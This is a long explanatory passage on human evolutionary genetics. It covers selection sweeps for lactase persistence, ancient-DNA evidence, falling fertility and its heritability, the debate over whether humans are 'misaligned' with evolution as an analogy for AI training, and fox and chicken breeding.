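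| Case | s | Generations from 0.1% to 50% | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 0.02 | 345 | 9,700 |
| Illustration | 0.05 | 138 | 3,900 |
| Lactase persistence, all regions studied | 0.011 to 0.017 | 406 to 628 | 11,400 to 17,600 |
| Lactase persistence, British Isles | 0.01 to 0.063 | 110 to 691 | 3,100 to 19,300 |

The times for all regions are longer than the history of dairying in Europe, which is possible because the sweep is unfinished in most places. The variant's frequency today is about 75 per cent in the British Isles, 40 per cent along the Rhine and Danube and 5 per cent in south-west Asia. If its frequency was 0.1 per cent when farming reached Britain about 6,000 years ago, and immigrants did not change it, s must have averaged about 0.037 to bring it to 75 per cent today. That is within the published range, which is wide because the British estimate is based on only nine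 ancient copies of the variant.

The formula slightly underestimates how long the milk-digesting variant takes to spread. One copy is enough to digest lactose, so while the variant is rare, nearly all its carriers get the full benefit. Once it is common, many of the remaining copies of the old version are in people who also carry the new one and can digest milk, so selection cannot remove those copies. Allowing for this raises the estimate from 6.9/s to about 7.9/s generations, or 50 more generations if s is 0.02.

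The calculation also explains why a sweep can go unnoticed for so long. Going from 0.1 to 1 per cent takes 2.3/s generations, a third of the total time. With s at 0.02, that is about 3,200 years in which at least 98 people in 100 carry no copy. An archaeologist with a few dozen skeletons from that period would probably conclude that nothing was happening, so the variant may first appear in the record long after selection began.

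### Selection in the farming era

*Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) reports hundreds of examples of genetic selection besides lactase persistence. Until recently, geneticists knew of only about twenty in Europe and the Near East. If culture usually solves problems before genes can, as Waring and Wood propose, there should be few from the past few thousand years. The study covers 15,836 ancient people who lived over the past 18,000 years, 10,016 of them with newly reported data, and 6,438 modern people.

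Migration is the main difficulty in such work. A variant may become common in a region because it helped people there, or because newcomers who already had it moved in. For each of 9.7 million variants, the team first predicted how common it should be in each group, based on how closely everyone in the sample was related. They then tested whether knowing when people lived improved the prediction. If a variant consistently became more common, or consistently became rarer, across many times and places, beyond what ancestry could explain, they took that as a sign of selection.

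Researchers identified 479 places in the genome where they put the probability of selection above 99 per cent. A looser threshold gave 7,689. They expected half of those signals to be false, which implies more than 3,800 real cases. But selection in a consistent direction accounted for only about 2 per cent of the changes in gene frequency. The rest came from migration, chance and selection that kept changing direction.

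The typical effect was small. Among the strongest signals, excluding one dense region of immune genes, the median s was 0.86 per cent. Akbari and colleagues define s so that the log-odds rise by s/2 each generation, so the formula uses 0.0043 and gives 6.9/0.0043, or about 1,600 generations (some 45,000 years). In the 10,000 years since farming began, such a variant would rise from 10 per cent to about 33 per cent.

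Some variants spread much faster, surprisingly including two that raise the risk of disease. One greatly increases the risk of coeliac disease, in which gluten from wheat damages the gut, yet it rose from almost nothing to about 20 per cent in the past 4,000 years among people who ate wheat. The researchers suspect that it protected its carriers against some infection. The other, which increases the risk of tuberculosis in people with two copies, rose to about 9 per cent between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago and then fell back to 3 per cent, perhaps because the diseases people faced had changed.

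So selection continued after cultural change sped up, and farming may have made it stronger. Selection on traits related to immunity, the heart and metabolism intensified in the Bronze Age, when people lived in larger populations with new diets and more livestock. In *How human evolution has been speeding up*, the anthropologist John Hawks says the study confirms a model of accelerating evolution that he proposed nearly twenty years earlier.

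The acceleration is less certain than the selection itself. If so many variants had been under steady selection for tens of thousands of years, many would by now be universal in some populations and absent from others, but geneticists find very few like that. Either selection was weaker before farming, or it was just as strong but kept changing direction, as with the tuberculosis variant. Akbari and colleagues find signs of both. The geneticist Sasha Gusev, whose comments on an earlier version of the paper helped them revise it, had called the picture of selection over the past 50,000 years "murky".

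The count of 479 also depends on a correction, because the team's raw statistics were much larger than chance alone should produce. The team set the threshold at the point where a larger statistic no longer made a variant more likely to affect some known trait in living people, and simulations supported this choice. Earlier studies give a reason for caution. Of the 38 signals they reported outside the immune region, 20 did not reappear in the new data, mostly because migration had distorted the earlier results.

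The results for complex traits, such as body fat, are harder to interpret. The researchers added up the small effects of many variants, as measured in people alive today, and tracked the total through time. Effects measured in modern Britons may not hold for a Neolithic farmer who ate different food and caught different diseases. They also found that variants now associated with longer schooling had become more common, even though there were no schools for most of that time. Broad Institute's *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution* warns that the results do not mean Europeans evolved to be smarter or healthier. The study also covers only one part of the world.

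Evidence from single variants with large effects avoids some of these problems, and it is enough to rule out the strongest form of the claim that culture has replaced genetic evolution. Culture can still preempt genetic adaptation to particular hazards, in Waring and Wood's sense.

### Cheap sugar

A sweet taste used to mean ripe fruit or honey, and therefore calories. People who liked these foods ate more of them when they could find them, but in most seasons the foods were scarce. The liking for sweetness is a proxy for calories, and a species can lose it when it is no longer useful. Cats, which live on meat, have lost a working copy of a gene needed to taste sugar. Humans still like sweetness enough to pay for drinks flavoured with saccharin, which is sweet but supplies no calories.

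Plantations, worked for a long time by enslaved Africans, made sugar cheap. *Sweetness and Power* (1985), by the anthropologist Sidney Mintz, traces how consumption then grew in England. Around 1700 the average person ate about 4 pounds (1.8 kg) of sugar a year, and by the first decade of the nineteenth century about 18 pounds (8 kg). By 1900 sugar supplied nearly a fifth of the calories in the English diet, or nearly 100 pounds (45 kg) a year for someone eating 2,500 calories a day. Consumption rose more than twentyfold in two centuries, or about seven generations.

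Seven generations is very little time for a gene variant to spread through a population. Suppose a variant that protected people from the effects of sugar made up 10 per cent of the copies of its gene in England in 1700, and had a selection coefficient of 0.014, in the middle of the range for lactase persistence. Three centuries later its frequency would be about 11.5 per cent. Even this probably overstates the increase, because much of the harm from sugar comes too late in life to affect how many children people have.

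The biologist Peter Medawar explained in the 1950s why that matters. If a variant kills its carriers at ten, they leave no children and it dies with them. If it kills them at sixty, they have usually passed it on already. A rough formula is

s ≈ d × r

where d is the extra chance of dying at a certain age if one lacks a protective variant, and r is the share of a lifetime's reproduction that people still have ahead of them at that age. Suppose d is 0.1. At twenty, r might be 0.9, so s is 0.09 and the protective variant goes from 0.1 to 50 per cent in about 77 generations. At fifty-five r might be 0.01, counting the few men who still become fathers. Then s is 0.001 and the same rise takes 6,900 generations, or more than 190,000 years, although just as many people die.

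The figure for fifty-five somewhat understates selection. Grandparents help to raise grandchildren who carry some of their genes, so dying lowers a grandparent's inclusive genetic fitness. Sugar can also do harm earlier. Tooth decay can lead to dangerous infections at any age, and obesity and diabetes can make it harder to conceive or complicate a pregnancy. But sugar is only one cause of obesity and diabetes, and most deaths from type 2 diabetes occur well after people have finished having children.

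Genetic change in this area has been slow so far. Akbari and colleagues found that variants associated with more body fat today became rarer over the past 10,000 years, lowering the predicted level by about one standard deviation, a measure of how much people differ. Their evidence also suggested selection against the combined genetic risk of type 2 diabetes, but the result narrowly missed their threshold for significance.

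The researchers connect this with an old proposal that hunter-gatherers' bodies stored fat against times of hunger, and that this became a disadvantage once people farmed. This does not obviously fit with the skeletons of early farmers, which show that many were badly nourished. The researchers suggest, however, that famines may have been too rare for stored fat to help much. Refined sugar cannot have caused most of the change, since nearly all of the change came before sugar was cheap. If the trend had continued since 1700, it would have lowered predicted body fat by about 0.03 of a standard deviation, far too little to notice.

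### When genes follow

The sweep formula can put both foods on one scale. If selection with coefficient s lasts for T years and a generation takes G years, the log-odds of the favoured variant rise by about

s × T / G

The result for milk is 4.5, using an s of 0.014, 9,000 years of dairying and a generation of 28 years. That would take a variant from 1 per cent to nearly half the population. The result for sugar is about 0.01, using the s of 0.001 from the late-life example and 300 years. That would take a variant from 1 per cent to 1.01 per cent.

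A new food or habit therefore changes genes noticeably only if it affects how many children people have, and keeps doing so in the same direction for about 1/s generations. At an s of 0.02, that is 50 generations, or 1,400 years, which is longer than most customs last in a recognisable form. Suitable genetic variants must also exist. Mutation has produced lactase persistence several times, in Europe, Africa and the Middle East, perhaps because a single change near one gene is enough. Nobody knows of an equally simple change that would let people eat unlimited sugar without harm.

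People can also shorten T by dealing with the problem themselves. If every farming village had always had enough food and clean water, the variant for digesting milk might have stayed rare, and Europeans would have gone on making cheese. People have fluoride, dentists, insulin and artificial sweeteners to limit the harm from sugar. Britain began taxing sugary drinks in 2018, and manufacturers had reduced the sugar in many of them before the tax took effect. None of these measures works perfectly, but each can act within years or decades on harm that selection would barely reduce in ten thousand years.

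Even where genes did catch up, they did not end the new behaviour. Selection made drinking milk less dangerous, and people kept drinking it, probably with less reason to stop than before. If an outer optimizer scores only reproduction, it doesn't matter whether an agent gives up a habit or comes to tolerate it. A genetic variant for tolerating milk was available, so the genes changed to suit the culture.

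## Contraception and low fertility: has selection lost control of human behaviour?

Sugar mostly harms people after they have had their children, whereas contraception directly reduces how many they have. A gene variant that led its carriers to have an extra child would spread far faster than one that protected them from diabetes at sixty. In the meantime, births have fallen almost everywhere, and many people who could raise five children have one or none. Writers on AI risk often cite this as the clearest example of agents escaping the process that made them.

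### How far births have fallen

The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have if, at every age, she gave birth at the rate women of that age do now. A population needs a rate of about 2.1 to replace itself. Two children replace two parents, and the extra 0.1 makes up for the slight surplus of boys at birth and for girls who die before having children.

The UN's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the global fertility rate at 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. These are still the UN's latest projections because the next edition has been delayed until 2027, according to the newsletter *The Swing Voters of Multilateralism*. IFFS Lens, an atlas built on the same data, shows 130 of 237 countries and territories below 2.1 in 2023, and births falling from a peak of 146.1 million in 2012 to 132.1 million in 2023. Fertility rates in single countries can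 change very quickly. In the Philippines, national surveys found a rate of 2.7 in 2017 and 1.7 in 2025, according to Philstar's *UN agency* (2026).

World fertility may already be below replacement. In *Terra Incognita* (2026), the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick added recent birth registrations that they think the UN had not fully taken into account. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* gives their result as no more than 2.19 births per woman for 2026, compared with the UN's 2.23. They put the global replacement level at about 2.20, since death rates and the ratio of boys to girls vary between countries. They acknowledge that the difference is small enough to be a measurement error.

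Population will keep growing for decades on either estimate, because the large generations born when fertility was higher are now having children. The UN (2024) expects a peak of around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect about nine billion in 2056.

These rates count births, but selection depends on children who grow up and have children themselves. Before modern medicine, women in many societies gave birth five times or more, and nearly half the children died before adulthood. The human population grew very slowly for most of its history, so the average woman cannot have had many more than two children who survived to become parents. If growth was 0.05 per cent a year, the average would be 2.03. An average of about two surviving children is therefore not new, but people now keep to it, or go below it, when they have the food and medicine to raise many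 more.

### What contraception changed

The combined pill prevents ovulation and a condom keeps sperm from the egg, but people who use them still want sex. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that the brain makes sex pleasurable without checking whether it can lead to a child. Such a check would have been of little use to our ancestors, who usually conceived eventually if they had sex often enough. With reliable contraception, a birth depends much more on whether somebody wants a child.

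Modern contraception cannot be the whole explanation, because births fell in some places long before it existed. French couples began having smaller families in the late eighteenth century, largely through withdrawal and abstinence. Some hunter-gatherers have limited their families by infanticide. Kaj Sotala's *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* cites anthropological work on the Ache of Paraguay, who killed about a fifth of their children, and the Ayoreo of Bolivia, among whom 54 of 141 recorded births ended in infanticide. A family that moves camp every few days can carry only a few infants. Farmers can put children to work early, and they have tended to have larger families.

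People adjusted the number of children they had to their circumstances long before they could buy condoms. Modern contraception made this safer and far less cruel, and it gave women a method they could control themselves. But it doesn't explain why so many people now want small families.

Fertility is trending downward in 219 of the 236 countries and territories that Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick studied. They considered common explanations, including housing costs, economic insecurity, changing norms and smartphones, and found none that could account for the fall by itself. According to their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), most of the drop has come outside the rich countries and among women with less money and schooling. Theories that blame wealth or women's careers alone have trouble explaining this pattern. Fernández-Villaverde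 and Norrick conjecture instead that modern life makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. Education takes longer, careers demand more in the years when people might have babies, and parents expect to spend more on each child.

The conjecture is broad and hard to test, but it fits simple arithmetic, given that children come in whole numbers. If one woman in ten stops at two children when she would have had three, the average falls by 0.1. If another one in ten has none when she would have had two, it falls by a further 0.2. Together these changes take a country from 2.1 children per woman to 1.8, even though four women in five have done nothing differently.

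### Which genes are becoming more common

Natural selection still acts on humans. The anthropologist Holly Dunsworth explained why in *We are not the boss of natural selection. It is unpwnable*, responding to David Attenborough's claim in an interview that humans had put a halt to it. Selection needs only that people differ in how many children they have and that genes account for some of the difference. In rich countries nearly every child now survives, so there is less room for selection through early death. But some people have four children and others none, so there is still plenty of room for selection through births.

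Geneticists can look for selection directly. Jonathan Beauchamp's *Genetic evidence for natural selection in humans in the contemporary United States* (2016) studied Americans of European ancestry born between 1931 and 1953. He calculated polygenic scores for each person, which add up the small effects of many gene variants to predict a trait such as height or years of schooling, and checked whether people with high scores had more or fewer children. The clearest result was that people whose genes predicted more schooling had slightly fewer children. He estimated that selection was lowering the genetic prediction by about a month and a half of schooling per generation.

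Augustine Kong and colleagues, in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment* (2017), tracked the change in genetic data on 129,808 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990. The average genetic score for education fell by about 0.01 of a standard deviation per decade. They thought the true genetic change might be two or three times as fast, because the score captures only part of the genetic influence. People with high scores had fewer children and had them later, even among people with the same amount of schooling.

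In the ancient DNA from Europe and the Near East, variants now associated with longer schooling became more common over the past 10,000 years. In twentieth-century Iceland, they became less common. Neither result is much use for predicting how educated anyone will be. Average schooling in the United States rose by several years during the twentieth century, far more than a genetic change equivalent to six weeks of schooling. The reversal may not last. If births are now falling fastest among less educated women, the difference in family size that drives this selection should shrink.

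Later work has looked for variants associated with the number of children itself. Iain Mathieson and colleagues (2023), in *Genome-wide analysis identifies genetic effects on reproductive success and ongoing natural selection at the FADS locus*, studied 785,604 people of European ancestry and found 43 places in the genome associated with either family size or childlessness, each with a tiny effect. Many were linked to reproductive biology, such as the timing of puberty and menopause, or to people's age when they had their first child.

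These studies share some weaknesses. They are mostly about people of European descent who were willing, and lived long enough, to give a DNA sample. Parents pass on a home as well as genes, so a genetic score for education partly measures the kind of family someone grew up in. A variant associated with large families in one country or generation is also often not associated with them in another, which makes forecasts less reliable. *Hidden heritability due to heterogeneity across seven populations* (Tropf et al., 2017) compared genetic influence estimated within single populations with influence that held across all seven. Pooling the populations removed almost none of the heritability of height, but up to three-quarters of the heritability of number of children.

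### How long a rebound would take

If children from large families tend to have large families, fertility should eventually rise again. The breeder's equation, R = h²S, gives a rough estimate of how fast.

Here the trait is the number of children, and the selection differential S has an unusually simple form. Take two women, one with one child and the other with three. The women average two children each. But three of the four children come from the larger family, so the average child's mother had (1 + 3 + 3 + 3)/4 = 2.5. Large families contribute more people to the next generation simply by being large. In general the difference is

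S = variance / mean

where the variance measures how widely family sizes are spread around their average. In the example it is 1, and 1/2 gives the 0.5 by which 2.5 exceeds 2.

Suppose a country averages 1.5 children with a variance of 1.5 and a heritability of 0.2. Then S is 1.5/1.5 = 1, and R is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, so the next generation will average 1.7 children. Later changes depend on whether the variance grows along with the mean.

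| Generation | h² = 0.2, variance rises with the mean | h² = 0.2, variance stays at 1.5 | h² = 0.1, variance rises with the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 1.70 | 1.70 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 1.88 | 1.70 |
| 3 | 2.10 | 2.04 | 1.80 |
| 4 | 2.30 | 2.18 | 1.90 |

On the most favourable assumptions, the country returns to replacement fertility in three generations, or about 85 years. This is far faster than the spread of lactase persistence, because the trait under selection is reproduction itself, so S is as large as it can be. But 0.2 may be too high. An earlier study by Tropf's group put the share that common gene variants explain at about 0.1, and with that value the recovery takes six generations, or about 170 years.

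Jason Collins and Lionel Page built a forecast on this reasoning in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely in the foreseeable future* (2019). The UN's forecasters assume that once a country has moved from large families to small ones, its fertility will drift towards a long-run average and stay there. Collins and Page replaced that fixed average with heritable fertility. In their model, people from large families partly share their parents' tendency to have more children and make up a growing proportion of the population, so fertility rises again and the world's population ends up larger than the UN expected.

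The UN has since lowered its population forecast for 2100, from 11.21 billion in the 2015 edition to 10.18 billion in the 2024 edition, according to Qazinform. This does not refute Collins and Page, because their mechanism takes generations to have a visible effect. Still, the economists Geruso and Spears (2023) report that population scientists generally expect the world's population to start shrinking within the lifetimes of children born today, and that the decline may then be fast.

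### If customs keep changing

The calculation above holds only if the environment stays the same for 85 years. A gain of 0.2 children per woman in a 28-year generation is about 0.007 a year. Between 1990 and 2024, global fertility fell by about 0.031 a year, more than four times as fast. In the Philippines, fertility fell by one child per woman in eight years, and selection would take five generations to reverse that at 0.2 a generation.

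Fertility can't keep falling like that for ever, because it can't go below zero. When the fall slows, the small, steady effect of heredity might become noticeable. Whether it does depends on what people are doing by then. Martin Kolk, Daniel Cownden and Magnus Enquist modelled this in *Correlations in fertility across generations* (2014).

Kolk and colleagues' model treats low fertility as a result of lifestyles that people pick up partly from their parents and partly from everyone else. When a single new lifestyle leads to small families, fertility falls as it spreads, then recovers because those who resist it have more children, who tend to resist it too. But they found that if such lifestyles keep arriving quickly, fertility can stay low indefinitely. For example, long years at university might keep families small for a time, until after several generations most people descend from those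 who were never tempted by university. A new form of entertainment or way of living alone might then appeal to exactly these people, and their resistance to university would not protect them against it.

Their lifestyles pass between people without any genetic change, so a rebound can be cultural too. A religious community that teaches its children to want large families will grow if enough of the children stay, whether or not its members carry any special genes. Collins and Page and the Kolk group agree that the resemblance between parents and children pushes fertility upwards, but they differ over what else will happen. Fertility has long been declining in many countries, from causes that seem to change from one decade to the next. This makes the assumption of a stable environment look the weaker of the two for the coming century, though nobody knows which is better for the next thousand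 years.

The correction lag for low fertility falls between those for milk and sugar. Selection could act on low fertility within a few generations, faster than it could for either diet, but the behaviour may have changed form several times by then. Each change alters which genes are associated with large families, so some of the earlier adaptation is lost.

### A motive or a result

In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Nate Soares argues that people regularly give up inclusive genetic fitness for other things they value. He uses this claim to support a forecast about AI, but it doesn't depend on that forecast. He asks readers to imagine an operation that would replace their enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that did the same job for reproduction more effectively. Someone who cared above all about spreading their genes would accept, he says, but most people would refuse, and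 not because they had worked out the effect on their grandchildren. He also asks whether parents would feel that nearly everything had been lost if their children could live on in silicon, without genomes. He assumes they would not, because parents love their children rather than their children's DNA.

Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, by contrast, presents humans as a great success for evolution. Cannell measures this roughly by the number of copies of human genes in existence. There are eight billion people and, according to figures in the comments under *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, between 100,000 and 300,000 chimpanzees, so humans are about 27,000 to 80,000 times as numerous. Cannell argues that if intelligence normally led a species to stop reproducing, we should expect to find the ruins of intelligent dinosaurs that died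 out soon after building cities. He doesn't think it matters that people seldom reason about their genes, because a brain that runs on about 20 watts does better with rough proxies.

Soares is talking about motives and Cannell about results, so to that extent both can be right. People can care about scenery, music and their children and still become very numerous. The argument from ruins is weaker than it seems, though. We know of only one species that ever developed science and industry, and its history is not over, so the absence of failures tells us little.

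Cannell debated the point with a pseudonymous critic, TekhneMakre, in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* TekhneMakre replied that population growth was a by-product. People invented farming and medicine because they wanted food and health, and more of their children survived as a result. TekhneMakre argued that people show what they want when they are rich enough to choose, and that most then have few children and hardly any men volunteer to donate sperm. Cannell pointed to exceptions, including fertility doctors who went to prison for secretly fathering children. He also objected that calling the present abundance temporary assumes the disaster it is supposed to prove.

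He is entitled to set aside predictions of extinction, but expecting a fall in numbers no longer depends on them. If the UN or Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick are right, the human population will peak within the lifetime of many people now alive because of how many children people choose to have, without war or food shortages.

### Is population size the right score?

Population size is a flawed measure of a species' success even before the population starts to fall. The result depends on which species are compared, as the people arguing with Cannell noticed. Humans outnumber chimpanzees, but insects vastly outnumber humans. By total weight, plants outweigh all animals, and cattle outweigh people because people breed them for food.

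A deeper objection is that selection makes a variant more common relative to its alternatives, even if the total number of copies falls. Sotala gives an example from a biology textbook. Some fruit bushes evolve trunks and shade their neighbours, which die. The tall plants spread until every plant has a trunk and stands in the shade of the others, with less energy left for fruit. Selection favoured trunks at every step, but the plants now produce fewer offspring than the bushes did.

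In reply to such cases, Cannell says that populations ruined by a selfish gene die out and others take their place, so selection also works on larger groups. Selection does work on groups, but species die out far more rarely than individuals die, and most biologists think selection between individuals is usually much stronger. Cannell adds that the exact measure of success is a quibble, since humans are plainly not a failure by any measure.

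If the score is relative frequency, however, humanity as a whole cannot have one. The variants of a gene always add up to 100 per cent, so some can gain only if others lose. If every couple in the world had half as many children, no variant would become more or less common as a result. By this measure, neither falling fertility nor a population of eight billion shows whether humanity has failed or succeeded. The measure applies only to comparisons between people, or between what one person did and what he could have done. A man who could raise six children and raises one has done badly by it, but most of his neighbours have too, so his genes lose nothing relative to theirs.

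In *Have we really forsaken natural selection?*, the AI researcher Katja Grace suggests that natural selection in the broadest sense favours whatever tends to exist, including ideas, tools and the rocks at the bottoms of mountains. By that standard, people may be doing remarkably well even if they have few children, because humanity, or something it cares about, might spread to other galaxies and last for an immensely long time.

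Readers objected that this was group selection under another name, and that the equations for how gene frequencies change contain no term for total existence. A simpler difficulty is that staying alive helps with almost any aim, whether a person wants children, music or revenge, so humanity's survival is very weak evidence of which aims its members have. The measure is also too easy to satisfy, since rocks do well on it.

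### Does selection have a goal?

Sotala thinks the whole dispute begins with a mistake about fitness, which he illustrates with a moth-breeding example. A keeper who prefers light moths has 100 moths, each carrying two copies of a gene that has a light and a dark version. Of the 200 copies, 120 are light and 80 are dark, so the light version has a frequency of 0.6. The keeper breeds from all 36 moths with two light copies, 36 of the 48 with one of each, and 8 of the 16 with two dark copies.

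If each chosen moth contributes 100 copies of the gene to the next generation, the light version goes from 120 copies to 5,400, a fitness of 45, and the dark version goes from 80 to 2,600, a fitness of 32.5. The frequency of the light version rises to 0.675. The keeper was selecting for light moths. It would be odd to say that he was aiming at fitness, because the two fitness values measure how strongly he favoured light moths.

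Sotala argues that people still have the traits that selection favoured in our ancestors, such as sexual desire, a wish for children and a willingness to look after them, along with many others that compete with these. He cites a 2022 survey in which 22 per cent of respondents neither had children nor wanted any, so the other 78 per cent either had children or wanted them. In his view, people weigh their desires much as foragers did but decide differently because their circumstances have changed.

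One long comment accepts most of this but still disagrees. The keeper could have chosen the colour at random. In the wild, soot on English trees made dark moths harder for birds to see, and when the air became cleaner, light moths had the advantage again. The favoured colour changed twice, but each time it was the one that helped moths survive and reproduce. This is a reason to treat reproduction as what was being selected for, and colour as a means to it. People's desires can stay the same while leading to fewer children, which is all the original argument depended on.

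Sotala answered by separating a weak claim from a strong one. He accepts the weak claim, that a trait may have different effects in new conditions, whatever it was once good for. The strong claim is that behaviour will become unrecognisably different from what was selected, and he doesn't think this has happened in humans. On birth rates, he has a point. Most people still want children and love the ones they have. A fall from three children to two, or even to one, is a large change in reproduction but not in what people care about. But his 78 per cent would be the same in a country with one child per family as in one with five, so it is a poor guide to how much reproduction has changed.

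By the end of the dialogue with Cannell, TekhneMakre had given up the phrase "misaligned with evolution", because evolution has no plans or preferences about the future for people to be misaligned with. TekhneMakre proposed the narrower term "selection-misaligned" for cases where a process selects strongly for one thing and produces a planner that pursues another. Soares had already granted that evolution cannot want anything, but he didn't think this made the human case more comforting.

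The narrower description is better, and it also answers the claim that selection has lost control of human behaviour. Selection never controlled decisions as people made them. It only changed which kinds of people were around to make later ones, and it still does. The birds that ate light moths off sooty trees were only looking for food, whereas Sotala's keeper has a goal. If his moths come out dark, he can see that he has failed and choose different parents next time.

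## Foxes, broiler chickens and laying hens: selection by someone who can see ahead

Sotala's moth keeper is imaginary, but real breeders have done the same job for thousands of years, and some have kept careful records. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, thinks breeding is a better guide than natural selection to what AI training will produce. An experiment on foxes in Siberia and two chicken breeding programmes show what breeders can achieve by looking ahead and what they can still miss.

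### Forty years of choosing tame foxes

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes only for tameness at the institute he directed in Novosibirsk. He wanted to know whether this alone would produce the other features of domestic animals, such as floppy ears and white patches. His colleague Lyudmila Trut took over after his death in 1985. *Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999) describes the experiment's first forty years.

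Belyaev started with 30 males and 100 vixens, mostly from a commercial fur farm in Estonia. Every month from the age of one month, an experimenter offered each pup food by hand while trying to stroke it. Each pup took the test once in a cage and once loose among other pups, where it could choose whether to approach. The tests stopped at six or seven months, and the team then sorted the foxes into three classes. Class III foxes run away or bite when handled, Class II foxes put up with handling, and Class I foxes wag their tails and whine. In the sixth generation the team had to add a higher class, the "domesticated elite", for foxes that whimper for attention and lick people as dogs do.

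By the 1990s the team was letting only 4 or 5 per cent of the males and about 20 per cent of the females breed. Nobody trains the foxes, and most live in cages with only brief contact with people, so that differences in tameness will reflect their genes. The team also swapped newborn pups between mothers and transplanted embryos, and estimated from this work that genes account for about 35 per cent of the variation in how defensively foxes react to people.

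These figures allow a rough forecast from the breeder's equation. If tameness follows a bell curve, the top 5 per cent of males average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean, and the top 20 per cent of females average 1.40. Each sex supplies half the genes, so S is the average of the two, 1.73. R is then 0.35 × 1.73, or about 0.6 of a standard deviation per generation. After four generations, the average fox should be tamer than 99 per cent of the founders.

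The share of elite foxes rose, but much more slowly than that. The last column of the table shows how far the average fox was from the threshold for being elite, assuming that tameness follows a bell curve and the threshold stayed fixed.

| Generation | Elite foxes | Average fox, in standard deviations from the elite line |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 0.9 below |
| 20 | 35% | 0.4 below |
| 30 to 35 | 70 to 80% | 0.5 to 0.8 above |

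Between the tenth and twentieth generations the average moved by about half a standard deviation, less than a tenth of the forecast. One likely reason is that the 35 per cent figure describes fear and aggression, and eagerness for company may be less heritable. The four classes also can't show which of two elite foxes is tamer. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* notes that the team periodically bred its foxes with animals from other Siberian farms to limit inbreeding. This must have brought back some genes for fear and slowed progress.

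The foxes' bodies changed along with their test results. After 12 generations, their resting level of corticosteroids (stress hormones) was slightly more than half that of unselected foxes, and after 28 to 30 generations it had halved again. Selected pups begin to show fear at nine weeks or later, compared with six weeks for unselected pups. Several tame foxes escaped from the farm for days, but all came back. That is some evidence that the tameness lasted outside the tests, although Trut thinks they would probably have died in the wild.

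The change was also narrow. Trut's team had selected for friendliness to people, and this did not make the foxes gentle with each other. When the team tested tame pups in a group, the pups snarled fiercely at each other as they competed for the person's attention.

Such close supervision costs money. The herd shrank from 700 in 1996 to 100 in 1998 because the institute could not afford to feed the animals or pay the staff. The experiment survived, and in *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*, Trut counts 58 generations of selection by early 2017.

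### The foxes' Canadian ancestors

*The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traces Belyaev's foxes to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada, where people had been breeding foxes since the late nineteenth century. So he did not tame wild foxes in ten generations, as popular accounts often say. One of the first farmers on the island wanted jet-black fur, and his partner preferred white bands on the long outer hairs. Breeders also had a strong reason to keep docile foxes, because experts of the time believed they produced more young, and a breeding pair could sell for 30,000 Canadian dollars. A 1922 photograph shows Leo Frank, a promoter of the industry, with a fox in his arms. In 1928 he supplied 65 pairs to start fox farming in Russia.

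Genetic evidence supports this history. *Missing history of a modern domesticate* (Rando, Alexander and colleagues, 2024), which Trut co-authored, examined DNA inherited only from the mother in 369 foxes from ten farm populations. All the lineages it found are native to North America.

So Belyaev probably did not have to wait for new mutations. He brought together gene variants already present, and Lord and colleagues think this is why he succeeded so quickly. They mention that dogs bred from nervous founders became more nervous within three generations. Belyaev's attempt with wild river otters ended because few would breed in captivity.

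*Human Social Evolution* reports that after about fifty years of breeding in captivity, most of the founders were still aggressive, fearful or both, and only a few were calmer and more curious. The farmers had been mainly interested in fur. After ten generations of selection for tameness, nearly a fifth of the pups were eager for human company.

Lord and colleagues object more strongly to the claim that tameness brought the other features with it. White patches occurred in 12 per cent of the selected foxes and 1 per cent of the unselected ones, and curled tails in 9 per cent and 1 per cent. But white patches, and occasionally floppy ears, had already appeared in Canada. They would count such a trait as a consequence of tameness only if it became more common when selection began, reached a higher level in the selected population, and occurred most often in the tamest individuals. No trait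 in the foxes met all three conditions, partly because nobody had published data on the last. They add that both populations were small enough for chance to produce large differences, and that the experimenters, who could see each fox's ears and coat, may have favoured dog-like animals without realising it.

Wright and colleagues (2020) replied in *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*. They accepted some of the points about the foxes' origins but thought the conditions were so strict that they excluded features found in nearly all domestic animals. Zeder (2020), in *Straw Foxes*, and Trut's group also objected. In *Reply to Zeder and Trut et al*, Lord, Larson and Karlsson called the domestication syndrome an attractive hypothesis that needed evidence.

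The same three authors replied to Wright's group in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome*. They pointed out that many studies that seem to show smaller brains in domestic animals use the wrong wild relative, for example by comparing alpacas with guanacos when alpacas descend from vicuñas. Their critics may still be right that the conditions are too strict, but it is reasonable to ask whether the tamest foxes have the most white patches, and researchers could check.

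Neither side doubts that selection made the foxes tamer. Their history also shows how much a breeder depends on the variation available. Fur farmers tried for decades to produce foxes that would breed more than once a year, and failed. Belyaev's team hoped tame foxes would, as dogs do. A few vixens mated out of season, but in forty years none of the resulting pups survived to adulthood.

### Chickens that outgrew their legs

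Martin Zuidhof and colleagues (2014), in *Growth, efficiency, and yield of commercial broilers from 1957, 1978, and 2005*, measured how breeding had changed broilers, the chickens raised for meat. The University of Alberta had kept two populations without further selection, one since 1957 and the other since 1978. The researchers raised both alongside a commercial strain from 2005 and gave all three the same modern feed, so the differences were genetic. At 56 days old, the 1957 birds weighed 905 grams on average, the 1978 birds 1,808 grams and the 2005 birds 4,202 grams.

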